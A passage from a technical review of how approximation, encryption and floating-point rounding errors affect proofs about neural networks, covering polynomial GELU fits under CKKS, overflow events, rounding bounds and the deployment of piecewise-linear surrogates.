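Polynomials also appear in fast code for unencrypted data. To compute eˣ, a program typically writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between −0.347 and 0.347. It then approximates eʳ with a polynomial and multiplies by 2ᵏ, which only changes the exponent of a floating-point number. On that interval, the degree-5 Taylor polynomial is within 0.000004 of eʳ.

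*A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU* (2024) describes a GELU that approximates the tail probability of a normal variable by a sum of exponentials a·exp(−b·x²), with a and b chosen to minimise the largest error. The code squares x, computes the sum, subtracts it from 1 if x is positive, and multiplies by x. The last step multiplies the error in the probability by |x|, so the GELU needs its own error bound. Encrypted inference can't use either method, because finding k and checking the sign of x both require comparisons.

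### Which GELU the network uses

*Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey, lists three formulas for GELU:

- the exact one, x·Φ(x)
- the tanh formula, ½x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³)))
- the sigmoid formula, x·sigmoid(1.702x).

The tanh formula differs from the exact one by at most about 0.00047, near x = ±2.7. At x = 2.7, Φ(x) is 0.996533 and the tanh expression that replaces it is 0.996708. Multiplying the difference by 2.7 gives 0.00047. The sigmoid formula differs from the exact one by much more, up to about 0.020 near x = ±2.3.

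The name "GELU" can refer to either the exact formula or the tanh formula. *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (2026) takes the tanh formula as the definition, while *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) notes that many frameworks offer the exact version but older code and some hardware still use the tanh formula. The difference of 0.00047 hardly matters next to a surrogate error of 0.01, but it matters when the polynomials are very accurate. It is larger than the proved output error of an entire digit classifier described below. If f uses one formula and the polynomial approximates the other, the engineer has to add the difference to the activation error e.

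### Fitting the polynomial

The *minimax polynomial* of degree n has the smallest possible largest error on a given interval. Chebyshev proved that a polynomial has this property exactly when its error reaches its largest size at n + 2 or more points, with alternating signs. The Remez algorithm uses this to find the polynomial:

1. Choose n + 2 points in the interval.
2. Solve a linear system for the polynomial whose errors at those points are equal in size and alternate in sign.
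3. Find where the error is actually largest, and move the points there.
4. Repeat until the largest error matches the error at the points.

Ali, So and Avestimehr (2020), in *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks*, give a case that is easy to check. On [−a, a], the minimax polynomial of degree 2 for ReLU is

x²/(2a) + x/2 + a/16.

The minimax quadratic approximation to ReLU on [−a, a] is alternately above and below ReLU by a/16 at −a, −a/2, 0, a/2 and a. Its maximum error grows in proportion to the interval's width. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (Woo, Ryu and Kim, 2026) proves that this holds for ReLU at every degree.

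Smooth activations are much easier to fit. Kern and colleagues explain why with two standard bounds for polynomials of degree n on [−1, 1]. For ReLU, whose slope jumps by 1 at zero, the first bound gives an error of at most 4/(π(n − 1)), so a tenfold improvement takes about ten times the degree. The second bound applies to functions that equal their Taylor series near every point of the interval:

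error ≤ 4M·ρ⁻ⁿ/(ρ − 1).

Here ρ > 1 measures how far the function extends into the complex plane before it meets a singularity, and M is its largest absolute value on the corresponding region. Each extra degree divides this bound by ρ. For tanh, the nearest singularities are at ±iπ/2, which limits ρ as follows:

| Interval | Limit on ρ for tanh | Extra degrees for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
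| [−1, 1] | 3.43 | about 2 |
| [−4, 4] | 1.47 | about 6 |
| [−10, 10] | 1.17 | about 15 |

Exact GELU has no singularities, so its approximation error eventually falls faster than the rate for any fixed ρ. The simplified tanh formula does have singularities, as *Ghosts of Softmax* points out, so it is harder to fit than exact GELU at high degrees. GELU's advantage over ReLU shrinks as the interval widens. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) reports that input ranges can be so large that no practical polynomial fits well.

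Higher-degree polynomials also take more computation to evaluate under CKKS. Each multiplication that depends on the result of an earlier one uses up one of a limited number of levels, and restoring them requires a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping. With Kern and colleagues' evaluation method, degrees 60 to 119 need eight levels per activation layer and degrees 120 to 247 need nine. Their experiments therefore use degrees 119 and 247, the highest that eight and nine levels allow.

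They also fit a separate polynomial to each neuron's range, instead of the usual one per layer. This reduced the error at high degrees by a factor of at least 4.7 on one benchmark and at least 18 on another. It adds little computation because CKKS normally encodes coefficients as a list with one entry per position.

To bound the fitting error, they compare each polynomial with a piecewise-polynomial reference within 10⁻¹⁰ of GELU. On each piece, the difference is a polynomial, and they find its extreme points from the eigenvalues of a matrix. They assume that the computed eigenvalues are correct, which a strict proof would have to check.

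### Outside the fitted interval

Woo and colleagues give the example of a degree-14 polynomial fitted to ReLU on [−1, 1]. At x = 1.5, where ReLU is 1.5, the polynomial's error is about 4,090.

Any polynomial of degree n is a weighted sum of the Chebyshev polynomials T₀ to Tₙ. These stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1], but beyond it Tₙ grows roughly like (x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ/2. T₁₄ is about 355,000 at x = 1.5, so a weight of 0.01 is enough to cause an error in the thousands. T₁₁₉ reaches about 10¹⁶ at x = 1.05. Smooth activations give the high-degree terms much smaller weights, which delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

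Fitting the polynomial on a wider interval reduces the risk that an input falls outside it but increases the error inside it. *Domain extension* instead first applies another polynomial, which leaves small inputs almost unchanged and squeezes larger ones back into the fitted interval. The resulting clipping error is bounded as long as the inputs stay within a wider interval. For GELU, that error can still be large, as it can with a clipped table.

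Woo and colleagues choose the interval that minimises the mean squared error over an assumed distribution of preactivations. This is a sensible way to improve typical accuracy, but an average error can't serve as the activation error e.

### Overflows from sampled ranges

Designers of encrypted networks usually estimate preactivation ranges from sample data, sometimes doubling them as a precaution. Kern and colleagues call it an *overflow event* when an input pushes any preactivation outside its polynomial's interval. The polynomial can then output a huge value, which pushes preactivations in the next layer even further outside their intervals. CKKS stores numbers modulo a large integer, so values that grow too large wrap around and corrupt the result. The server can't detect this because the values are encrypted.

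To find overflows, they start from an ordinary image and use gradients to search for a small rotation, shift and amount of noise that push preactivations away from the centre of their ranges. They compute the gradients on f, because those of the polynomial network are numerically unstable. All the networks in this test use GELU:

| Task | Changes to the inputs | Overflows, sampled ranges | Overflows, proved ranges |
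|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | up to 15% of each feature's range | 0.05% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | none, but images from another collection | 5.18% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | rotation up to 23°, shifts up to 20%, slight noise | 12.30% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, smaller network | rotation up to 17°, noise | 0.10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, larger network | rotation up to 17°, noise | 46.70% | 0% |

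In the second row, one image in 19 overflowed without any search, when the inputs came from another collection of digits. On the larger photograph network, nearly half the images overflowed after changes that left them looking realistic. Kern and colleagues also ran some of the digit inputs through the encrypted circuit, where every overflow led to an arithmetic error.

The zeros in the last column are proved, because the ranges come from the layer-by-layer method described earlier and hold for every input in the region. But proved ranges are wider than sampled ones, so the polynomials fit less closely. The larger photograph network classified 77.28% of test images correctly with sampled ranges and 75.13% with proved ones.

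An overflow also invalidates any proof about the deployed function, because e bounds the polynomial's error only on the fitted interval. An engineer who inherits a circuit with sampled ranges must first prove that no input in the specification's region pushes an activation's input outside its range.

### Which proved errors are small enough

For each polynomial network, Kern and colleagues also prove a bound on how far any output can differ from the original's. The output ranges below are those they observed on the dataset:

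| Network | Activation | Degree | Observed outputs | Proved error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, 64 and 32 neurons | ReLU | 27 | −5.3 to 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Credit risk, 64 and 32 neurons | GELU | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.000004 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | ReLU | 119 | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | GELU | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.000308 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | GELU | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 |
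| CIFAR-10, smaller | ReLU | 247 | −16.2 to 14.7 | 49.08 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | GELU | 119 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 26.98 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | GELU | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | GELU | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, smaller | GELU | 119 | 1.0 to 634.8 | 3.87 |

A classification transfers only if the top class leads by more than twice the error. This required lead is negligible for the GELU networks on credit risk and digits. It is also attainable for the smaller CIFAR-10 network at degree 247, where a top-class softmax probability of at least 87% guarantees the required lead of 1.86. At degree 119, the same network would need a lead of 54, but its observed outputs span only 31. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the required lead exceeds the span of observed outputs even at degree 247. The four-layer ReLU digit network is borderline, since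 its required lead of 5.86 is guaranteed only at top-class probabilities of about 99.8% or more.

A polynomial network can be accurate even when its error bound is too large to be useful. At degree 119, the smaller CIFAR-10 network with GELU lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so its typical errors must be far below 26.98. The bounds cover the full input space, but most specifications concern a much smaller region. Repeating the analysis on that region should give a smaller bound without changing the deployed polynomials.

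The GELU figures may be too favourable for two reasons. Kern and colleagues trained nearly all the networks with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero and narrows the preactivation ranges, so errors would probably be larger without it. The GELU bounds also rely on Theorem 4.2, whose printed formula has the sign error noted earlier, so they are valid only if the code uses a correct version.

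*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) presents the previous method, ZonoPoly. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and computes preactivation ranges with zonotopes, whereas the 2026 method uses a stronger single-network verifier. On the four-layer ReLU digit network, the newer method's proved errors were about 1.2 times smaller than ZonoPoly's. Switching from ReLU to GELU reduced the digit network's proved error far more, by a factor of about 9,500, although the two networks were trained separately.

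Smooth activations are the better choice for encrypted inference, even though complete verifiers need piecewise-linear ones. Kern and colleagues note that many leading verification techniques don't readily apply to high-degree polynomials either. In principle, a polynomial network avoids the open question about the exponential function, because its output is a single polynomial in the inputs. But with four activation layers of degree 119, that polynomial can have degree 119⁴, or about 200 million, so transferring a proof from g is a more realistic way to prove a property of such a network.

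### From the surrogate to the encrypted circuit

The transfer passes through four functions: the surrogate g, the smooth network f, the polynomial network p and the encrypted circuit c. At every input,

|c − g| ≤ |f − g| + |p − f| + |c − p|.

Suppose the running example is to run under CKKS, with the specification y ≥ −0.87. A polynomial of degree 5 can follow tanh to within 0.00042 on [−1, 1], and every preactivation stays in that interval. The Lipschitz recursion multiplies this error by 4.4, which gives 0.0019. For the encryption, take an error of 0.0001, the size that Kern and colleagues measured on the CIFAR-10 networks. With the surrogate at spacing 0.125, the gaps are:

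| Link | Size | Status | Lower limit on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of g | | proved | −0.8572 |
| From g to f | 0.0068 | proved | −0.8640 |
| From f to p | 0.0019 | proved | −0.8659 |
| From p to c | 0.0001 | measured | −0.8660 |

The specification holds with a slack of 0.0040, provided the encryption error never exceeds its measured size by more than this slack. The same specification was false with 8-bit tables for [−4, 4].

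The encryption error comes from rounding when CKKS encodes the numbers and from random noise it adds for security. Kern and colleagues report the largest error over a sample of inputs, so another input or another draw of the noise could give a larger one. Their formal definitions include a function that bounds the error of a whole circuit, but the last step of the proof is still missing because they leave a precise noise model to future work. They expect that model to add a probabilistic term.

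The encryption error can exceed the polynomial error. For a GELU network that forecasts electricity demand, the proved polynomial error is 0.00000036, while the measured encryption error is about 0.000001. In such a case, raising the polynomial's degree does little to reduce the total error, and the engineer should compare the remaining slack with the encryption error before reporting the property as met.

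If the specification concerns only the deployed function, the engineer can leave out f and bound the difference between g and p directly. On each linear piece, the surrogate minus the polynomial is a polynomial, so bounding the activation error no longer involves tanh or Φ. The choice between GELU formulas then doesn't affect the proof, because f only supplies the weights.

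## Rounding error in floating-point inference

A transferred proof holds for f on the real numbers, but most inference code uses floating-point arithmetic. Floating point keeps a fixed number of significant bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Deploying the surrogate g instead doesn't avoid this, because g is also a function on the real numbers. Rounding errors are usually tiny in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic they can exceed the gap between f and g.

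### Why the order of operations matters

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the exact answer, 1.

A dot product with thousands of terms can be summed in a huge number of orders. GPUs split the sum among many threads, and libraries choose the split based on the hardware and the matrix sizes, which depend on the batch size. Because the order affects rounding, the same input can produce slightly different outputs on another device, after a library update or in a larger batch. A rounding bound has to cover every order that may occur.

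### A bound for one dot product

The *unit roundoff* u is the largest relative error of a single operation, excluding overflow and extremely small results. It equals 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant bits (Murray 2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). The computed result is therefore the exact result multiplied by 1 + θ, where |θ| ≤ u.

In the dot product w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the code rounds each product once and then adds it to other terms at most n − 1 times, whatever the order. The computed sum thus contains each exact product multiplied by at most n factors of the form 1 + θ. Together, these factors differ from 1 by at most γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, so

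|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ·(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

A bias adds one more rounding. As long as nu is small, γₙ is close to nu:

| Arithmetic | u | Factor for n = 256 | Factor for n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (float32) | 0.00000006 | 0.000015 | 0.00024 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.00049 | 0.13 | 6.4 |
| 16-bit inputs and output, 32-bit sums | | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

A factor of 6.4 makes the bound useless. The last row describes what many GPUs do. The product of two float16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so it fits exactly into a float32 number, and the large error arises only once, when the code converts the finished sum back to 16 bits. An engineer therefore has to know the format used for the sums as well as the format of the stored numbers. Some GPUs can also shorten 32-bit inputs to 11 significant bits before multiplying, which produces errors of float16 size in nominally 32-bit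 code.

Rounding errors partly cancel in practice. *Mixed-Precision Communication-Avoiding SGD for Generalized Linear Models on GPUs* (2026) mentions a probabilistic model that replaces n, the number of terms, with a multiple of √n in the error bound. For 4,096 terms, this reduces the factor 64-fold, up to a constant. But the bound assumes that rounding errors are random, so it can fail for some inputs, and a proof over a whole region can't rely on it.

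### Library tanh and exponential functions

Activation functions also add errors. Documentation gives these in *units in the last place* (ulp), the spacing of floating-point numbers near the result. One ulp equals u for results between 0.5 and 1, and is smaller for smaller results. *tanhf 2u6*, Arm's source code for a single-precision tanh, gives a maximum error of 2.58 ulp, which occurs at an input near 0.062 and amounts to only about 0.00000001 there. *For everything I long to do*, a page with a table of library errors, lists 1 ulp for the exponential and 2 ulp for tanh.

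NVIDIA bases the errors it lists for its GPU functions on extensive but not exhaustive tests, and states that they are not guaranteed bounds. A user's post on NVIDIA's forum, *Larger than expected / documented error in erfcinvf()*, reports an error of 4 ulp for a function with a documented maximum of 2. AMD's *HIP math API* gives errors relative to the C++ standard library instead of exact values, so the library's own error must be added to bound the total error. NVIDIA's *Single Precision Intrinsics* lists a fast approximate tanh, which needs a separate bound.

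For a 32-bit function of one variable, testing all 4.3 billion inputs against a more precise reference finds the largest error. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision*, a comparison of several libraries, does this, so its single-precision figures are upper bounds. Double precision has too many inputs to test them all, so the largest errors it found there are only lower bounds.

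Even a small rounding error can break a property of the function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the activation softsign, which never decreases on the real numbers, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. The running example's proof that y ≤ 0 relies on tanh being increasing. The sums and products are harmless here because correct rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. But if the library's tanh decreases anywhere on [−1, 1], even by one ulp, the code may return a small positive y.

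### The running example in 32 and 16 bits

Suppose x is a number in the format used, and the library's tanh is accurate to 3 ulp, or at most 3u for outputs below 1. Multiplying by 0.5 or 2 is exact because it only changes the exponent. The other errors build up as follows:

1. The first neuron receives x exactly, so its output is off by at most 3u.
2. For the second neuron, computing 0.5x + 0.5 adds an error of at most u. Its tanh passes that on and adds 3u, for a total of 4u.
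3. The third neuron's preactivation inherits 0.6 × (3u + 4u) = 4.2u. Rounding the weight 0.6, multiplying and subtracting add at most 3u × 0.6 × (0.7616 + 0.7616) ≈ 2.7u.
4. The last tanh adds 3u, and doubling the result gives just under 20u.

The surrogate with spacing 0.125 has a minimum of −0.8572 and a gap bound of 0.0068. Subtracting the rounding bound as well gives the limit that the deployed code provably respects:

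| Format | Significant bits | Rounding bound 20u | Limit c for which y ≥ c is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.0000012 | −0.864 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.0098 | −0.874 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.078 | −0.942 |

In float32, increasing the margin from 0.0068 to 0.0069 more than covers the rounding error. The surrogate would need about 1,200 pieces on [−1, 1] for its gap bound to be as small as the rounding bound. In float16, the two bounds are equal at a spacing of about 0.15, so further refinement soon stops helping. The specification y ≥ −0.87 holds for f but has no proof for the float16 code. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the rounding bound exceeds the gap bound at any spacing below about 0.4.

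The true errors are probably much smaller. At x = −0.875, rounding every step correctly to float16 gives −0.85986, while f is −0.85983. The difference is about 300 times smaller than the bound, although one input doesn't show how large the worst-case error is.

The sensitivity weights from the Lipschitz recursion extend this calculation to larger networks. If ρⱼ bounds the rounding error in neuron j's preactivation and tⱼ the library error of its activation, the rounding bound is

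Σⱼ Sⱼ(Λⱼρⱼ + tⱼ),

plus the rounding in the output layer. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, also treat the activation's error as a separate term, but they work with relative errors. They show that a neuron's relative error is proportional to the sum of |wⱼxⱼ| divided by the size of the dot product itself. At x = 1, the third neuron subtracts two equal numbers, so that ratio is infinite, although the absolute error is at most 7u. A margin therefore needs absolute errors. The ratio is still useful for deciding which dot products to recompute in higher precision, which is what El arar and colleagues use it for.

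A deployed surrogate can have larger rounding errors than f. In its ReLU form, T(1) is a sum of four terms whose absolute values add up to 2.61, but the result is only 0.7616. With up to five roundings per term, the error can reach 13u, compared with 3u for the library's tanh. In float16, 13u is about 0.0064, slightly more than the activation error of a surrogate with spacing 0.25. Storing each piece as one slope and one offset reduces the error because the code adds only two terms.

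### Claimed proofs that rounding has broken

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a complete verifier, MIPVerify, on a trained network. They searched the edges of the verified regions and found inputs that the network misclassified when run in floating point, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. They also constructed a network for which CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gave wrong results.

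In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger. Inputs with the trigger change the network's answer, but the verifier still reports the network as robust. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues used a trigger that, as Murray describes it, depends on the execution environment, such as the summation order or precision, instead of the input. An engineer could therefore verify and test such a network on one machine and see it behave differently on another.

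These failures involve complete verifiers, inputs at the edge of a region or specially built networks, so one might expect a more conservative method to leave enough room for rounding. Murray tested this on a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It proves that no input within a given distance of an image changes the classification, using Lipschitz constants that overestimate the network's sensitivity. The three networks classify digits, clothing and small photographs:

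- Murray found 30 false certificates for each network in float32, but only at distances up to about 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. In float16, the distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.
- At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for any of the networks.
- Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving the real-valued function almost unchanged. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the clothing and photograph networks, it refuted 204 and 370.

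Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof with reasonable slack if the network was trained in the ordinary way and runs in float32. But neither the real-valued proof nor the test accuracy can distinguish such a network from one altered so that rounding errors break the proof. A rounding bound can, so the engineer needs one when the weights come from someone they don't trust.

### What a rounding margin costs

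Murray's own certifier adds such a bound. It checks that no value can overflow, carries the rounding errors to the output with spectral norms, and subtracts the resulting bound from the classifier's lead. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the usual distances. On ordinary networks in float32, it certified these shares of the test images:

| Task | Real arithmetic | With rounding bound | With bound and measurements |
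|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Running the same network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic gives measurements that bound the 32-bit rounding error. At a given input, this error is at most the difference between the two outputs plus the tiny 64-bit rounding bound. Measured activation sizes also tighten the 32-bit error bound for nearby inputs.

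A margin isn't always negligible, even in float32. The photograph network has the same hidden layers as the 62-class network, which lost only about one percentage point. Murray attributes the difference to the photographs' input vectors, which are much larger relative to the certified distance. The margin caused no loss in float64, but in float16 the method certified nothing.

A transfer should lose less than these figures suggest. Murray's certifier starts from a floating-point output, so it must subtract one rounding bound at the image and another for the inputs around it. In a transfer, the verifier proves the property of g in real arithmetic over the whole region, and the engineer subtracts the bound only once. Murray's theorems require activations computed without rounding, such as ReLU and hard tanh, so they apply to a surrogate in ReLU form but not to tanh or sigmoid, for which Murray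 expects one additional error term.

Bounds on rounding error often become too loose in deep networks. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) examined fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers. On ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, the error bound grew so much with depth that the study abandoned it as not useful in practice.

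Fixing the order of operations makes the output reproducible, so a test on one machine is valid for every machine that runs the same arithmetic. The rounding error remains, and the dot-product bound shrinks only if the fixed order has fewer successive additions. The main benefit of a fixed order is that it makes an exact model of the code possible. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests general software verifiers on network code for this purpose. According to Murray, the paper's largest network has about 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of the problems.

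### Errors inside the verifier

The verifier usually computes in floating point too, and an error there may lead it to certify a property that g lacks even in exact arithmetic. A margin for inference isn't designed to cover that. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their implementations.

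Mixed-integer solvers accept small violations of their constraints. A typical solver treats 0.00001 as 0. If a ReLU's preactivation has an upper limit of 1,000 and the binary variable a is 0 when the ReLU is off, the constraint "output ≤ 1,000·a" then allows an output of 0.01 when the ReLU should be off. These tolerances mostly cause spurious counterexamples, which can be detected by evaluating f. False proofs are more likely when rounding makes the solver discard a subproblem that contains a real counterexample.

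The solver's stopping rule can also lead to false proofs. Solvers often stop once their best solution is within 0.01% of the proved bound. For a minimum of −0.8572, this gap can reach about 0.00009, some 70 times the float32 rounding bound of the running example. The engineer should use the proved bound, not the value of the best solution.

There are three main remedies for the solver's own rounding:

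- *Outward rounding* rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the exact value always stays between them.
- *Exact arithmetic* uses fractions, but it can be slow. For the photograph network, the exact calculation of spectral norms took tens of hours. Murray replaced it with 64-bit arithmetic and a proved error bound, which took 19.5 seconds.
- *Proof checking* has the verifier record why each subproblem contains no violation. For a linear subproblem, the record can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. A small separate program then repeats the sum in exact fractions and confirms that the subproblems cover every case.

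Murray verified the theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. The verified theorems alone therefore don't guarantee that the certifier's results are correct.

None of these remedies accounts for rounding error during inference. For the earlier sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, a verifier that starts by cancelling the large numbers obtains the interval [1, 1], even with outward rounding. That interval is correct for the real numbers, but code that adds from left to right in float32 returns 0.

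## Deploying the verified surrogate itself

Deploying the surrogate g removes the gap between the verified network and the one in use, so only the arithmetic error in the inference code still needs a bound. The drawback is that the deployed network is not the one that people trained and tested.

### Replacing the activations without retraining

The weights stay the same, so the replacement takes five steps:

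1. Write the breakpoints, slopes and offsets in the number format of the device, including the lines beyond the first and last breakpoints.
2. Export the network with these functions, either as sums of ReLUs or as a table of slopes and offsets.
3. Confirm that the runtime evaluates the same functions.
4. Give the exported network to a complete verifier, with the specification tightened only by the rounding bound.
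5. Repeat the validation on the device.

Step 3 matters because a converter may substitute its own tanh, merge operations or switch to 8-bit numbers. If activations take 16-bit inputs, the engineer can test all 65,536 values and compare the results with the exported function. For wider formats, a reasonable test covers both sides of every breakpoint, two points inside each piece and several points in each tail.

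How the pieces were fitted also affects the export. *Flex-SFU* (Reggiani, Andri and Cavigelli, 2023) describes a hardware unit that joins chosen values at the breakpoints, so neighbouring pieces meet. *DAPA* (Xiang and Wang, 2026) fits each piece separately, without forcing the pieces to meet. The engineer would have to close any jumps before converting the function to ReLUs, or use a verifier that can encode jumps.

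Preactivation ranges now have to hold only for g, and the engineer can choose breakpoints for accuracy on sample data without proving a bound on the activation error.

### Accuracy after the replacement

Replacing a trained network's activations with approximations usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. In *Uni-SFU*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) put piecewise approximations into 700 trained image classifiers. Of these, 71% lost at most 0.08% accuracy and 7% lost more than 0.5%. The average loss was below 0.08% for networks with one type of activation, but 1.12% for the nine networks with four types. Some of the pieces were quadratic or cubic, so a piecewise-linear surrogate would need more pieces to be as accurate.

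Xiang and Wang used 16 straight pieces for GELU and compared two ways of fitting them. One minimises the squared error with equal weight on all inputs. The other gives more weight to preactivations that occur often:

| Network | Original | Equal weights | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, image accuracy | 75.51% | 73.82% | 75.51% |
| ViT-Small, image accuracy | 81.40% | 80.81% | 81.41% |
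| DeiT-Base, image accuracy | 83.32% | 83.13% | 82.90% |
| GPT-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 29.37 | 36.50 | 29.47 |

Weighting by frequency nearly always preserves accuracy better, but it allows larger errors on rare preactivations, which a specification about unusual situations may depend on. One compromise is to cap the error on every piece and weight by frequency within that limit.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed language models can match the original's accuracy while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Validation should therefore compare g's decisions with f's one by one.

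Tests of g should include unfamiliar inputs and a check of calibration, which is how well the network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) deleted six layers from a 421-million-parameter network that chooses between named options. This changed 0.9% of its decisions on familiar kinds of questions but 9.1% on unfamiliar ones. On the familiar kinds, the calibration error rose from 5.9% to 39.2%, and rescaling the scores by a single fitted number brought it down to 3.6%. Deleting layers is a much bigger change than replacing activations with close approximations, so these figures illustrate what to test but don't predict how g will behave.

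Validation also has to run on the device. *Compress and Compare* (2024) describes a case from an interview study in which an object detector gave jittery outputs after quantisation. Its developers noticed only when they tested it on the device for a demonstration.

### How the gap bound limits the damage

The proof about g doesn't need δ, but δ lets the engineer reuse evidence about f. If δ bounds the difference between f and g in every class score, g can choose a different class only where f's top score exceeds its next highest by at most 2δ. The engineer can count these inputs from f's recorded scores. If they make up 3% of the validation set, at most 3% of the decisions on that set can change, so accuracy on it can fall by at most three percentage points.

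The actual number of changes is usually much smaller. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, estimates the share of changed decisions as

½ × (density of leads near zero) × (average size of the change in the lead).

The estimate includes a factor of ½ because only a shift that reduces the lead can change the decision, and in Felicio's experiments compression reduced leads about as often as it increased them. Suppose 3% of inputs have a lead below 2δ = 0.02. The density is then 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 per unit of lead. If the lead changes by 0.002 on average, the estimate is 0.15%, compared with the guaranteed limit of 3%. The factor of ½ may be wrong for a surrogate, because chords on tanh always pull activations towards zero and so may shift leads systematically.

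The gap bound limits changes in confidence too. The odds of class k under softmax are

p/(1 − p) = 1/Σ exp(yⱼ − yₖ),

where the sum runs over the other classes j. Each difference yⱼ − yₖ changes by at most 2δ, so the odds change by at most a factor of exp(2δ). The probability p then changes by at most δ/2, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼. With δ = 0.06, no probability can change by more than 0.03.

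If an engineer proved δ only for the specification's region, these limits don't apply to validation inputs outside it. For recorded inputs, running g is simpler and gives the exact change. The bound is most useful for untested inputs and for trials that are hard to repeat, such as road tests. A road test runs the network in a feedback loop, so the engineer also needs the bound on the distance between the loops with f and g.

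### Slopes and feedback loops

Two functions with similar values can have very different slopes. In the running example, f falls as x increases from −1 to −0.88, with a slope of about −0.08 at x = −1. The surrogate g, with spacing 0.5, rises there with a slope of 0.15. A program that uses the slope to find a lower output would increase x when using f but decrease it when using g.

A chord's slope differs from the curve's by at most hM/2, where h is the spacing and M is the largest second derivative. Halving the spacing therefore halves the slope error but quarters the value error. The slope of g also jumps at every kink. The second derivative of g is zero on each piece, so g gives no useful information to an optimiser that relies on curvature.

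Training on the device also requires the activation's derivative, so Xiang and Wang fit a separate piecewise-linear function to the derivative of GELU. That function isn't the derivative of the deployed activation, so a proof about one doesn't apply to the other. Further training also changes the weights, so the engineer would have to verify the network again.

A small change in the controller's slope can change whether a feedback loop is stable. For example, if the state x is followed by 1.19x − 0.2u, and the controller's output u is tanh(x), one step multiplies a small state by about 1.19 − 0.2 = 0.99. Any state between about −0.40 and 0.40 then returns to zero. If T replaces tanh, its slope near zero is 0.9242, so the factor becomes 1.19 − 0.2 × 0.9242 = 1.005, and every state except zero drifts away. Yet the two controllers' outputs differ by at most 0.0141 when x is between −0.5 and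 0.5.

The opposite can also happen, because a smaller slope stabilises a controller that overcorrects. Either way, stability tests on the loop with f don't show that the loop with g is stable. Properties of the loop are easier to prove with g, though, because the engineer can analyse the controller that runs and doesn't have to account for a gap between f and g that grows over time.

### Speed and hardware

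According to *Mugi* (2026), software versions of smooth activations such as GELU can take tens or even hundreds of processor cycles. A piecewise-linear function needs a few comparisons to find the piece, then one multiplication and one addition. In a circuit that Xiang and Wang designed for reprogrammable chips, a 16-bit GELU took 320 nanoseconds, while a version with 16 straight pieces took 20 and needed one multiplier block instead of eight.

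More pieces need more hardware. Reggiani and colleagues report these figures for their unit:

| Pieces | Area (µm²) | Power (mW) | Latency (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,572 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 8 | 3,593 | 1.7 | 8 |
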